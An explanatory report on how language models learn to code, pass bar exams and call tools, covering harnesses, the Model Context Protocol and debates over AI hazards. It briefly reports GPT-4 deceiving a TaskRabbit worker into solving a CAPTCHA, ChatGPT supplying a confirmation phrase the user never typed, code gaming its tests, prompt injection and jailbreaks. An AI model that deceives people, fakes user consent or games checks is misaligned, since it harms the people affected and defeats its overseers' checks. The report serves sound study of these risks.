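# What large language models can do in programming, legal examinations and tool use, and what hazards follow

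## How a language model comes to write code, answer examinations and use tools

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023, people who argue that the dangers of AI deserve serious attention have often cited these models' ability to write working programs, pass bar examinations and act on other computer systems through software tools. The first two abilities come from training, while tool use depends at least as much on the ordinary software around the model. That software reached a wide public in 2023 with plugins and function calling.

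### From predicting text to solving tasks

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They collect a very large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network assign a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the token that comes next, so the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to more text.

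The training text includes public code, programming manuals and forum answers, along with statutes, court opinions and study guides. The next line of a program depends on what its variables hold, and the next sentence of a judgment depends on the rule the court has just stated, so a network predicts better if it captures these dependencies. It learns them from the text, without anyone entering the rules of Python or contract law. Training on prediction alone produces a model that can finish a half-written function or essay.

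Pretraining alone does not produce a model that reliably answers questions. Given an examination question, a pretrained model may well produce another, because question papers list one question after another. Developers address this with instruction training, in which they train the model on requests paired with good responses, and then usually on human preferences. In the preference stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, the developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons, and they adjust the LLM towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, identifies estimating a hidden reward from noisy preferences as its main difficulty. A fluent answer with a wrong citation can win a comparison if the person judging it doesn't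 look the citation up.

A further stage replaces the human judge with an automatic check wherever one exists. The model attempts a problem, and a program checks the attempt and gives a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a common version, which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass, the average reward is 0.25, each passing attempt scores about +1.7 and each failing attempt about −0.6. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less so. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore identifies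 the hard part as exploration, which means finding any successes at all among a vast number of possible responses.

Code suits this method very well. A programmer can write unit tests, which are small programs that run a function on known inputs and compare its output with the right answer. A computer can then run these tests on millions of attempts with no person involved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions that a database can settle, and games as the fields where such checks exist, but does not list law.

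Some legal work can be checked automatically. A multiple-choice question has an answer key, and a database lookup can confirm that a cited case exists. But no routine check can settle whether the case supports the argument or whether the argument is any good, and two competent lawyers may grade the same essay differently. To extend automatic checking to more legal work, *Closing the Loop* proposes writing statutes as code, verifying the code formally and using the verifier's result as the reward. One component of the reward measures whether the exceptions in the code match those in the statute's sections. This method should work best for provisions that resemble formulas, such as tax thresholds and filing deadlines. It is less clear how it would handle a statute that depends on the meaning of "reasonable".

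A model can learn to pass automatic checks without solving the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of code that exploits gaps in its tests. Tests also cover only what their writer thought to check, which may not include security or readability.

### The tool-use loop

However well trained, the model only outputs text. Without tools, a person has to carry out each step the model suggests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open standards in this area, the model then has no access to what actually happened, infers the missing facts, and can send the work in the wrong direction for hours.

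A tool is a piece of functionality, such as a file search or a payment, that a developer makes available to the model. The model requests a tool with a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Software called the harness passes text to the model, runs its tool calls, returns the results and limits what may run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The steps it describes closely match those in OpenAI's *Function calling*. To illustrate them, suppose a landlord asks an office assistant to find the signed lease for the Elm Street flat and email it to Maria at maria@example.com.

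Before any of this, the developer has described two tools in text that the harness sends along with the request. In shortened form:

```
search_files: Find files in the user's documents folder.
    inputs: query
send_email: Send an email from the user's account.
    inputs: to, subject, body, attachment
```

These descriptions are all that the model receives about the tools; the program code behind them stays with the developer. According to OpenAI, its system inserts the descriptions into the model's instructions in a syntax on which the company has trained the model. The model's first output is then a call instead of a reply:

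```
{"id": "call_1", "name": "search_files",
 "input": {"query": "Elm Street lease signed"}}
```

Nothing has happened to any file yet. The harness reads this text, runs a search on the landlord's computer and produces a result with the same identifier, so that the model can match the two:

```
{"id": "call_1", "result": ["leases/elm-street-signed.pdf",
                            "leases/elm-street-draft.pdf"]}
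```

The harness now sends the model everything so far: the tool descriptions, the landlord's request, the first call and its result. This accumulated text is the model's context, and in this basic form of the loop it is also the model's only record of the task. The next output is a second call:

```
{"id": "call_2", "name": "send_email",
 "input": {"to": "maria@example.com",
           "subject": "Signed lease, Elm Street",
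           "body": "Dear Maria, the signed lease is attached.",
           "attachment": "leases/elm-street-signed.pdf"}}
```

The harness connects to the mail service with the landlord's stored credentials, sends the message and returns the result `"sent"`. On the next pass, the model outputs a sentence telling the landlord that the lease is on its way. Since this output contains no tool call, the loop ends.

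If the model had picked the draft instead of the signed copy, the harness would have sent the draft, and no error would have alerted the model. Some mistakes do produce errors, such as a message that a departure date must be in the future. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that harnesses pass these execution errors to the model so that it can correct its next call. Files and web pages also enter the context as text, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, a technique known as prompt injection.

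### Permissions and credentials

The same call can have different effects in different harnesses. For example, the sample code in OpenAI's guide includes a `send_email` function that prints the address and message on the programmer's screen and returns the status "sent", but sends no email. A model connected to this function would produce exactly the same text as it does when an email is really sent, and would report success.

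The model can therefore act only through the harness and the accounts that the harness can use. If the developer describes no email tool, the model cannot email the lease. If the landlord's credentials allow reading mail but not sending it, the mail service rejects the request, whatever the model wrote. OpenAI also advises developers not to have the model fill in values that the program already has. For example, a refund tool can take the order number from the program and leave the model no field for it. OpenAI recommends this to make the model's task easier, but it also prevents the model from entering the wrong order number.

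Credentials are usually access tokens, strings that a service accepts as proof of permission. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules on authorisation, an authorisation server interacts with the user and issues the token, and the software around the model then makes requests on behalf of the "resource owner". The Agentic AI Foundation identifies this owner as the person whose calendar, code repository or bank account is involved. In the example, Maria receives an email from her landlord. The mail service can handle it without any indication that a model composed it.

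A harness can also ask a person before it runs a call. According to the protocol's documentation, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application that runs every call without asking anyone can still comply. The documentation also lets developers choose how users interact with the tools. Among other things, it requires the servers that provide the tools to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and it requires applications to treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server.

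### The Model Context Protocol

Early on, a developer who wanted to connect a model to a calendar, a database and a code repository had to write a separate connection for each, then write them all again for another company's model. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to replace these connections with a single standard. The project's introduction compares MCP to a USB-C port and lists Claude, ChatGPT and the code editor Visual Studio Code among the products that support it.

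The standard distinguishes a host, which is the AI application, from servers, which are programs that offer tools or data. The host creates one client, a connecting component, for each server. In the example that the Model Context Protocol (2026) overview gives, Visual Studio Code opens one connection to a server on the user's own machine that handles files, and another to a remote server belonging to Sentry. Each server supplies a list of its tools on request, and the host merges the lists into a single set for the model. When the model outputs a call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server and puts the result back into the conversation. With the version and identity fields left out, the landlord's file search would travel like this:

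```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_files",
            "arguments": {"query": "Elm Street lease signed"}}}
```

A revision of July 2026 made the protocol stateless, meaning servers no longer keep a session open between calls. If a shop's server creates a basket, it returns the basket's identifier as text, and the model has to copy that identifier into each later call. According to the documentation, server developers should treat the identifier only as a name and check the caller's authorisation on every call.

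It is hard to say exactly how widely developers use the protocol. The release announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million, and more than 950 servers in Claude's own directory. Both download figures come from parties with a stake in the protocol and include downloads by automated builds as well as by people, but even heavily discounted, they suggest that the protocol is in common use.

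### Running code and operating a screen

The lease example used two narrow tools. A shell tool, which runs typed commands on a computer, is much broader because it accepts any command, including one that runs a program the model has just written. This lets the model act through the code it writes. The model writes a program, the harness runs it, the error messages return to the context, and the model writes a corrected version. An observer can then infer little from the list of tools about what can happen. The model can do whatever the machine and the account running the commands allow, including using any passwords or tokens that the account can read.

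Some of these loops run on the model provider's computers. Anthropic runs web search and code execution itself, and several rounds, up to a fixed limit, may pass before the developer's application receives anything. Any approval step in the developer's code therefore does not run between those rounds.

Computer-use tools extend the loop to software that has no programming interface. The harness returns a screenshot as the tool result, the model outputs an instruction, such as to click at certain coordinates or type some text, and the harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, developers turn on computer use or browser use with a single entry that provides a fixed set of tools. Anthropic also says that it has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its published tool formats, including those for the shell, desktop and browser, and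 that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than a developer's own equivalents.

### Agents, benchmarks and contamination

An agent is a model in a harness that takes repeated actions towards a goal. For years the word had a dozen rival meanings. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison settled on this one: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The term "harness" is less settled. Many developers call the same thing a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how much the two words confuse practitioners.

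Researchers measure models and agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. For a plain model, the scorer compares an answer with a key or runs tests on code. Scoring an agent takes more care because its final message may not match what it did. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The score also depends on both the model and the harness, since the same model can finish more tasks with better tools or a higher step limit.

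Benchmarks share a problem called contamination, which is the presence of test questions and their answers in a model's training data. Developers gather text for the first stage of training from the public web, which contains solutions to programming exercises and past bar examination questions with model essays. A contaminated model may answer correctly from something close to memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on a new problem of the same difficulty. To reduce this risk, researchers can write new questions after the training text was gathered or keep a test set private. Checking an old result is harder because developers rarely publish their training text.

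## The argument from capability to hazard, and the objections to it

### From GPT-4 to function calling

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the earlier GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. It also called the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios". On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter argued that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as evidence but did not mention bar exams, programming or tools.

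A day later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced that ChatGPT would be able to use services such as Expedia, Instacart and Zapier, as well as OpenAI's own web browser and code interpreter. Red teamers, testers whom OpenAI had asked to attack the system first, found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse information users had shared. OpenAI therefore ran the model's code on a machine without internet access. It also limited the browser to GET requests, which fetch pages, and excluded operations such as submitting a form.

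Plugins from other companies could make POST requests, which submit something to a server, such as an order. OpenAI's documentation required developers to ask the user to confirm these requests. One developer, in the forum thread *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, told the model to pass on one of three set phrases only after the user had typed it. ChatGPT sometimes filled in "go for it" when the user had not typed it. A stricter input format solved the problem for this developer but failed for another. These are only two people's reports, but the design was clearly weaker than a button in the harness, because the confirmation reached the plugin through the model, which could write the phrase itself.

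On 13 June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) opened the tool-use loop to developers who built their own applications on its models. The confirmation requirement became advice that developers ask users before an application sends an email, posts online or makes a purchase. OpenAI also suggested that developers take data only from trusted tools. As a reason for caution, it cited an existing demonstration of prompt injection through a tool's output.

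### What the critics inferred

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, objected to plugins in *AI Safety Newsletter #1*. It argued that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its refusals, could now produce actions as well as text, and that less carefully trained models could use the same plugin infrastructure. Some researchers had proposed controlling advanced systems by confining them to written output, and plugins set a precedent against doing so. The center also pointed to competition. About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic connected its own model to Zapier, and through it to more than 5,000 applications. The center thought OpenAI had probably put pressure on Anthropic, but offered little evidence beyond the timing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director and a member of GPT-4's red team, told the Financial Times (2023) that plugins risked a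 world with humans "out of the loop".

*OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a similar warning. It lists the safeguards on plugins, including user confirmation, review before publication and isolated code execution, and concludes that function calling has none of them. That is slightly too strong, since a developer's harness can apply every one of them before it runs a call, although OpenAI no longer requires them. The post also lists abilities it describes as concerning, including help with dangerous chemistry, malware, phishing and political persuasion, but not passing the bar exam.

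It does appear in *Here's Why AI May Be Extremely Dangerous*, an opinion essay in Scientific American by Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience. Hunt began with GPT-4's exam results, described most such tests as tests of reasoning, and took the improvement over GPT-3.5 as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon. He expected AGI to improve itself without human help until people could no longer control it, and then to act through its electronic connections, through robots and by manipulating people. His model for self-improvement was AlphaZero, the Google program that surpassed all human chess players after nine hours of playing against itself. But the rules of chess determine who has won each game, and a system trying to become more intelligent in general has no comparable rule for judging whether a change has worked.

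The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit, comes closer than any of these texts to drawing equally on code, examinations and tools. It describes models that write working code, score highly in school and undergraduate examinations, and run as agents with tools, and then turns to the risks. But it also notes that the agents of 2023 struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops.

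### Four premises

Together, these texts suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Models have the ability in realistic conditions, where instructions are incomplete and nobody corrects each step.
2. The ability carries over to harmful tasks.
3. A user, an error or the model's own conduct turns the ability to harm.
4. Existing safeguards do not suffice to prevent that harm or keep it small.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Examinations and automated tests are weak evidence of ability in realistic conditions, because they usually give the model a complete question. Simulated workplaces and studies of people at work provide more direct evidence. Researchers have to test harmful tasks in isolated systems to learn whether an ability carries over to them, or measure uplift, which is how much better or faster a person performs with a model than without it. Recorded incidents are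 the best evidence that a person or a model has used an ability to cause harm, but they can't establish how often this happens unless someone also counts the harmless uses.

Safeguards need to be tested by attacking them, because a determined attacker will look for the requests that still succeed. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked. An average like this is weak evidence of how well safeguards resist such an attacker.

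The premises must also be about the same ability. A bar exam score and a successful hacking test do not together show that a model can do either legal work or hacking in realistic conditions. The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

The third premise, however, does not require harm to be common. If one agent action in a million caused serious damage, ten million actions would cause it about ten times. A hazard is a possible source of harm, while risk also includes how likely and severe the harm is. The first two premises are enough to establish a hazard from deliberate misuse, but estimating the risk requires the other two as well.

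In 2023, there was little direct evidence on whether these capabilities were hazardous, and some of it counted against the argument that they were. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI reported the preliminary conclusion that it probably could not yet do so, in a passage Haeggstroem quotes in slides for a webinar on ethics.

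### Means of harm and signs of ability

Code and tool calls can do damage directly. A program can delete files, and a tool call can send money to the wrong account. The harm depends on whether the program runs, what the account permits and whom it affects, whether or not the model is generally intelligent.

Passing an exam is rarely a means of harm. Poor legal advice can hurt a client, but Hunt cited the bar exam as a sign of general ability. Whether a pass shows general ability depends on the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability that people take it to measure. When a person passes, it suggests they also have skills the examiners never test, such as following a long conversation or noticing that a client is confused, because people who can pass usually have them. A language model may pass without having those skills. OpenAI itself wrote that GPT-4 made simple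 reasoning errors that did not seem to fit with its competence in so many fields.

This difference explains how people could share Hunt's conclusion that AI is dangerous without accepting his argument for it. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote that he had been thinking of misaligned incentives and hacking when he signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He also quoted Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that most of the signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a significant scientific advance. A warning about hacking doesn't depend on such an advance, though it still requires evidence that models can hack.

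### The objection that models only predict words

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, makes this objection briefly in getAbstract's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is*, where she says that a system like ChatGPT only strings together plausible next words. Critics who start from this view often conclude that a model cannot understand anything, and that people who warn about its abilities are mistaking fluency for thought.

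The journalist Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the later stages of training. When she asked GPT-2, an old model trained only on prediction, who was president in 1880, it continued her question with invented biography. One reader objected that a model still predicts tokens after the later stages, which merely shift the probabilities.

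Both are partly right. The reader is right about the output, but after training on rewards, the probabilities no longer simply estimate what a person would have written next. Piper probably overstates how much the later stages contribute, though. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from the prediction stage, and that training on human feedback did not improve its exam results. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks may have made the later stages more important since then.

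Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replies that a system has to understand what people are saying to predict the next word really well. The economist Gary Smith quotes this claim in Mind Matters' *AI-Lawyers Will Have Fools for Clients* and calls it circular. Experiments can avoid the dispute over the word "understand". *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models often appear to learn and use representations of the outside world. The UK government's paper cites a model that explained jokes nobody had told before, but also cites evidence that models did worse when researchers reworded questions so that they no longer resembled the training data. How much a model's score drops after such rewording is therefore a better guide to its ability than a description of its mechanism.

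The objection matters much less for tool use. If a harness sends whatever payment the model's text specifies, the payment goes through regardless of how the model produced the text. A related objection is that AI can't be truly dangerous unless it can affect the physical world, not just write text. Haeggstroem replies that an AI without robots can act through people. The forum post recounts a test in which GPT-4 deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into helping it solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs.

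### The objection that tests are not work

Smith mainly objects that people confuse passing a law test with being a good lawyer. His example is the LSAT, the American admission test for law schools. A lawyer quoted in his article says it is almost nothing like an ordinary working day. Smith imagines a lawyer whose client has received a plea offer. The lawyer has to weigh the evidence, the jury, the prosecutor's competence and how the client might come across as a witness, then estimate the chances of each outcome. Smith believes that no amount of training can prepare a language model to do this reliably.

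The gap he describes is real, and it weakens any argument that relies on an exam score alone to show competence at work. But his claim that training can never close the gap is a prediction that an imagined case cannot establish. A fair test would give lawyers and models the same case files and compare their estimates with what happened in court.

Tests can also understate what a model can do. According to the UK government's paper, better prompts, tools or surrounding software can improve a model's results after an evaluation, often at little cost. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* warns that brief interactions with these models are often misleading too.

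Causing harm may also require less reliability than professional work does. Suppose a model succeeds at some task in 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. In ten attempts, it has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about six chances in a million of succeeding every time. An employer usually needs a model that succeeds nearly every time, while an attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success. The comparison doesn't hold when a failed attempt raises an alarm, or when the attack has many steps that must all work.

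Smith's article contains evidence for one part of the argument he doubts. He mentions a website listing nearly a thousand cases in which a court found, or implied, that a party had relied on fabricated material generated by a model. If models are this unreliable and lawyers use them anyway, the hazard comes from error, so a model that is less able than its exam score suggests can still be hazardous.

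### The objection that harm depends on deployment

The forum post quotes Bender's response to plugins: "Letting automated systems take action in the world is a choice that we make." In testimony to the US Congress, Bender asked practical questions, including who is accountable for an automated system and which regulations already apply to its use. On this view, talk of what "AI will do" hides the companies and officials who decide what to connect AI systems to.

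Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a broader version of this objection. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan based on their joint paper, divides the spread of AI into four stages: new methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and adaptation. A language model belongs to the first stage, an AI code editor to the second, and individuals creating simple apps with AI to the third. Narayanan stresses the large gap between models and products, and argues that evaluating a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful. Progress in the first stage can therefore be fast while its effects on society arrive slowly.

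As a review in Jotwell explains, calling AI "normal" compares it with electricity and the internet, which were also transformative, and the hope is that society can control AI by ordinary means, without treating it as unprecedented. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that benchmarks do not always measure usefulness, that capability runs ahead of reliability, and that adoption is slow where safety is critical. It disagrees about scale, arguing that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. That may be right, but it does not show that ordinary controls would fail.

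A stronger reply is that slow adoption restrains some people much more than others. A hospital may take years to approve a tool that a fraudster can use without any approval. Competition can also leave people less free to make the choice that Bender describes, as the Center for AI Safety argued. And the person who chooses is often not the person harmed, as when a developer saves time by leaving out a confirmation step and a stranger receives an email sent by mistake.

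The history of the confirmation rule supports both sides. OpenAI required confirmation for plugins but only recommended it for function calling, which shows how quickly a company can relax a safeguard. It also brought the safeguard back elsewhere. According to a user in *This warning will scare some users*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, ChatGPT's later custom actions did not by default offer an "always allow" option for POST requests. OpenAI's current guidance for plugin developers, *Security & Privacy*, recommends confirmation prompts for destructive actions and no more access than a tool needs. Deployment choices therefore matter, but the argument from capability to hazard already accounts for them in its premise about safeguards. It is still uncertain whether developers will make good choices consistently enough.

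### The dispute in 2026

By 2026, some of the most prominent warnings came from people who build the models. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. He repeatedly described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explained as millions of systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, that work together at machine speed and can increasingly act in the world. Quartz also read the essay as a positioning statement by the head of a leading laboratory. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it does not make him wrong.

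The main capability cited in the argument had also changed. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This claim is about work rather than test results, so it partly answers the complaint about tests. But the share of code written by models doesn't measure how much of it people had to check or rewrite, and the companies that report such figures also sell the models.

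Everyday experience supported both sides. Piper described how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, modified a video game for her. When the game crashed, it found her screenshot of the error message and fixed the fault while she did other work. A reader replied that an Anthropic model had added a major feature to his project but introduced bugs that took so long to find that, at best, he saved no time. He asked why, if these tools were so productive, so much more new software had not appeared. Another reader agreed with Piper about word prediction but saw no reason to conclude that superintelligence would arrive within five to ten years. Recorded cases that year of agents acting without authorisation gave both sides stronger evidence to debate.

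Public demands had meanwhile become more ambitious. The 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months, has 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* has 134,015. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatures measure concern, but they are not evidence for any of the four premises.

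At least one forecast will be easy to check. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the work of lawyers, accountants and other professionals within 12 to 18 months. In February 2026, Smith called this "unrealistic blather", promised to assess the prediction after 18 months and invited readers to bet on the result.

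## Legal examinations: the bar exam and its counterparts

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers comes from a simulation of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours, write six essays in three hours and spend another three hours on two performance tasks. For each performance task, they use a file of facts and a small set of fictional laws to write a document such as a memo or a letter to a client. The multiple-choice and written halves are worth 200 points each. Each state sets its own pass mark out of 400, most commonly 270.

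### GPT-4's score of 298

In December 2022, Daniel Martin Katz, a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, reported that GPT-3.5 had failed the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. He thought a language model could well pass it within 18 months, and one did in about three. Katz helped test GPT-4 before its release, and he and three co-authors published *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* the day OpenAI launched the model, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* (2023). One co-author, Pablo Arredondo, had co-founded Casetext, which was launching a legal assistant built on GPT-4.

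For the multiple-choice half, the team used official questions from the exam's publisher, the National Conference of Bar Examiners. They told GPT-4 to answer as if it were taking the bar exam and to rank its three best choices. One version of the prompt also asked for a justification and a legal citation. They ran each version three times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Across these 18 runs, GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, which converts to 158 points on the exam's scale. The team graded the written half themselves and gave it 140 points, for a total of 298.

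As Katz told his college, the multiple-choice result left a lot of room for error in the written parts. GPT-4 scored 158 points on the multiple-choice section, so it needed only 112 of the 200 written points to reach a passing score of 270. It would still have passed if the graders had overrated its written answers by 28 points.

### From the 90th percentile to the 62nd

Scoring in the top 10% is a much stronger claim than passing, and it depends on which test-takers are in the comparison. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of OpenAI's figure. The National Conference doesn't publish percentiles for the exam, and OpenAI's technical report cites no source for the figure. An early draft by Katz and his co-authors mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts of this kind are from Illinois, which published them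 for its own, similar exam until 2019. In the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

February candidates are a poor comparison group because most of them failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median Illinois candidate scored about 264 in February and about 282 in July on the Uniform Bar Exam's scale. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 drops to about the 68th percentile. This correction is the hardest to dispute because it uses the same state's charts and changes only the month.

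Martínez's next steps need more assumptions. About 23% of July candidates nationally are also repeaters, so he estimated how first-time candidates alone would score. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and examiners scale the written half to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. He worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and first-time pass rate, and his table of percentiles implies a value of about 35. GPT-4's place follows from these two numbers:

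```
(298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations above the average
share of a normal distribution below that point ≈ 62%
```

To compare GPT-4 with qualified lawyers, Martínez removed the roughly 31% of first-time candidates who scored below 270. About another 31% of first-time candidates scored at least 270 but lower than GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of the remaining 69% (31/69 ≈ 0.45). Martínez gives this figure in his results section and tables, but he gives the 48th percentile in his abstract and introduction. The same calculation produces 48 for a score of 300, so he probably used a rounded score in the abstract.

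| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates, estimated | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Qualified lawyers, estimated | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 15th percentile estimate for the written half is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on that half, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them must have passed, because a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays, and he admits that his assumption is implausible for this reason.

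Even after every correction, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, which Martínez places at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. Percentiles above the pass mark also mean less on the bar exam than on most exams. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* points out that a bar candidate gains little from a high pass, whereas a higher LSAT score can win a place at a better law school.

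### How far to trust the written score

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test with 50 runs and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. The written score of 140 is much less certain. Bar examiners train for the job, follow detailed guidelines for each question and start by grading 30 sample essays blind to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz and his co-authors reported no rubric and no training in bar grading. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes without scores, and at first they knew which answers came from the model.

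They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, who awarded the same scores or higher ones. That makes favouritism a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that trained bar examiners would have agreed. If the true written score were only nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates on that half, though it would still pass overall with 289 points.

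Martínez also found that the wording of the prompt affected GPT-4's score, while temperature made no measurable difference. When he sent the model each multiple-choice question with only a request to answer it, it got 70.9% right. When he used the best settings from his earlier runs and added worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Members of the public who type in a legal question will probably get accuracy closer to the lower figure, because they won't supply worked examples.

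### Spotting the legal issue

Candidates can also tell a good deal about which law to apply from the wording of a bar question. In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, Barros, Moore and Barros-King gave GPT-4 many of the bar questions Katz had used, along with an essay exam and 98 multiple-choice questions from a first-year course in property law. GPT-4 did fairly well on the bar questions and badly on the property essay. The researchers think this is because the bar questions contain words that point towards the relevant rule, while the essay presents facts and asks only for a discussion of the issues.

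In one example, Beth sells a plot of land to Carl. The deed reserves a right for Abe, who owns the land next door, to use a driveway across the plot. Carl later blocks the driveway. In most American states, a seller can reserve such a right for herself but not for a third person, so Carl has a good case. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to discuss the legal issues, it produced a general list of points about rights of way and missed the rule. When they asked whether Abe's right was valid, it said the right appeared to be valid. They then named the rule in the question, and GPT-4 stated it correctly but made up an exception and again reached the wrong conclusion.

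Clients can rarely name the rule that decides their case, so a lawyer must first work out what kind of legal problem they have. The official commentary on the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct describes this as perhaps the most fundamental legal skill. A model that lacks it could earn a respectable bar score and still fail at the start of an ordinary consultation.

The study is small, however, and its main tests date from August 2024. In preliminary tests a year later, GPT-5 did well on some of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed. The results are good evidence that a model can score well on the bar exam despite this weakness, but not that current models still have it.

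### Multiple choice and essays in Japan

Japan's bar exam also has a multiple-choice part and a written part, and researchers have tested models on each. In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the 2024 multiple-choice paper with its original format and scoring. On many questions, candidates must judge several statements together, losing two points for one mistake and all the points for two.

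GPT-4.1 averaged 67 points out of 175, against a pass mark of 93. In constitutional law it got 8 points out of 50, where candidates need at least 20. Shin then trained the model further on papers from 2019 to 2023 and had it check each of its answers. This version passed, averaging 94.7 over three runs, while without the check it averaged 92.3. Training on a much larger set of single true-or-false statements didn't help, and the model scored 64. It seems to have needed practice with the exam's format at least as much as more legal knowledge.

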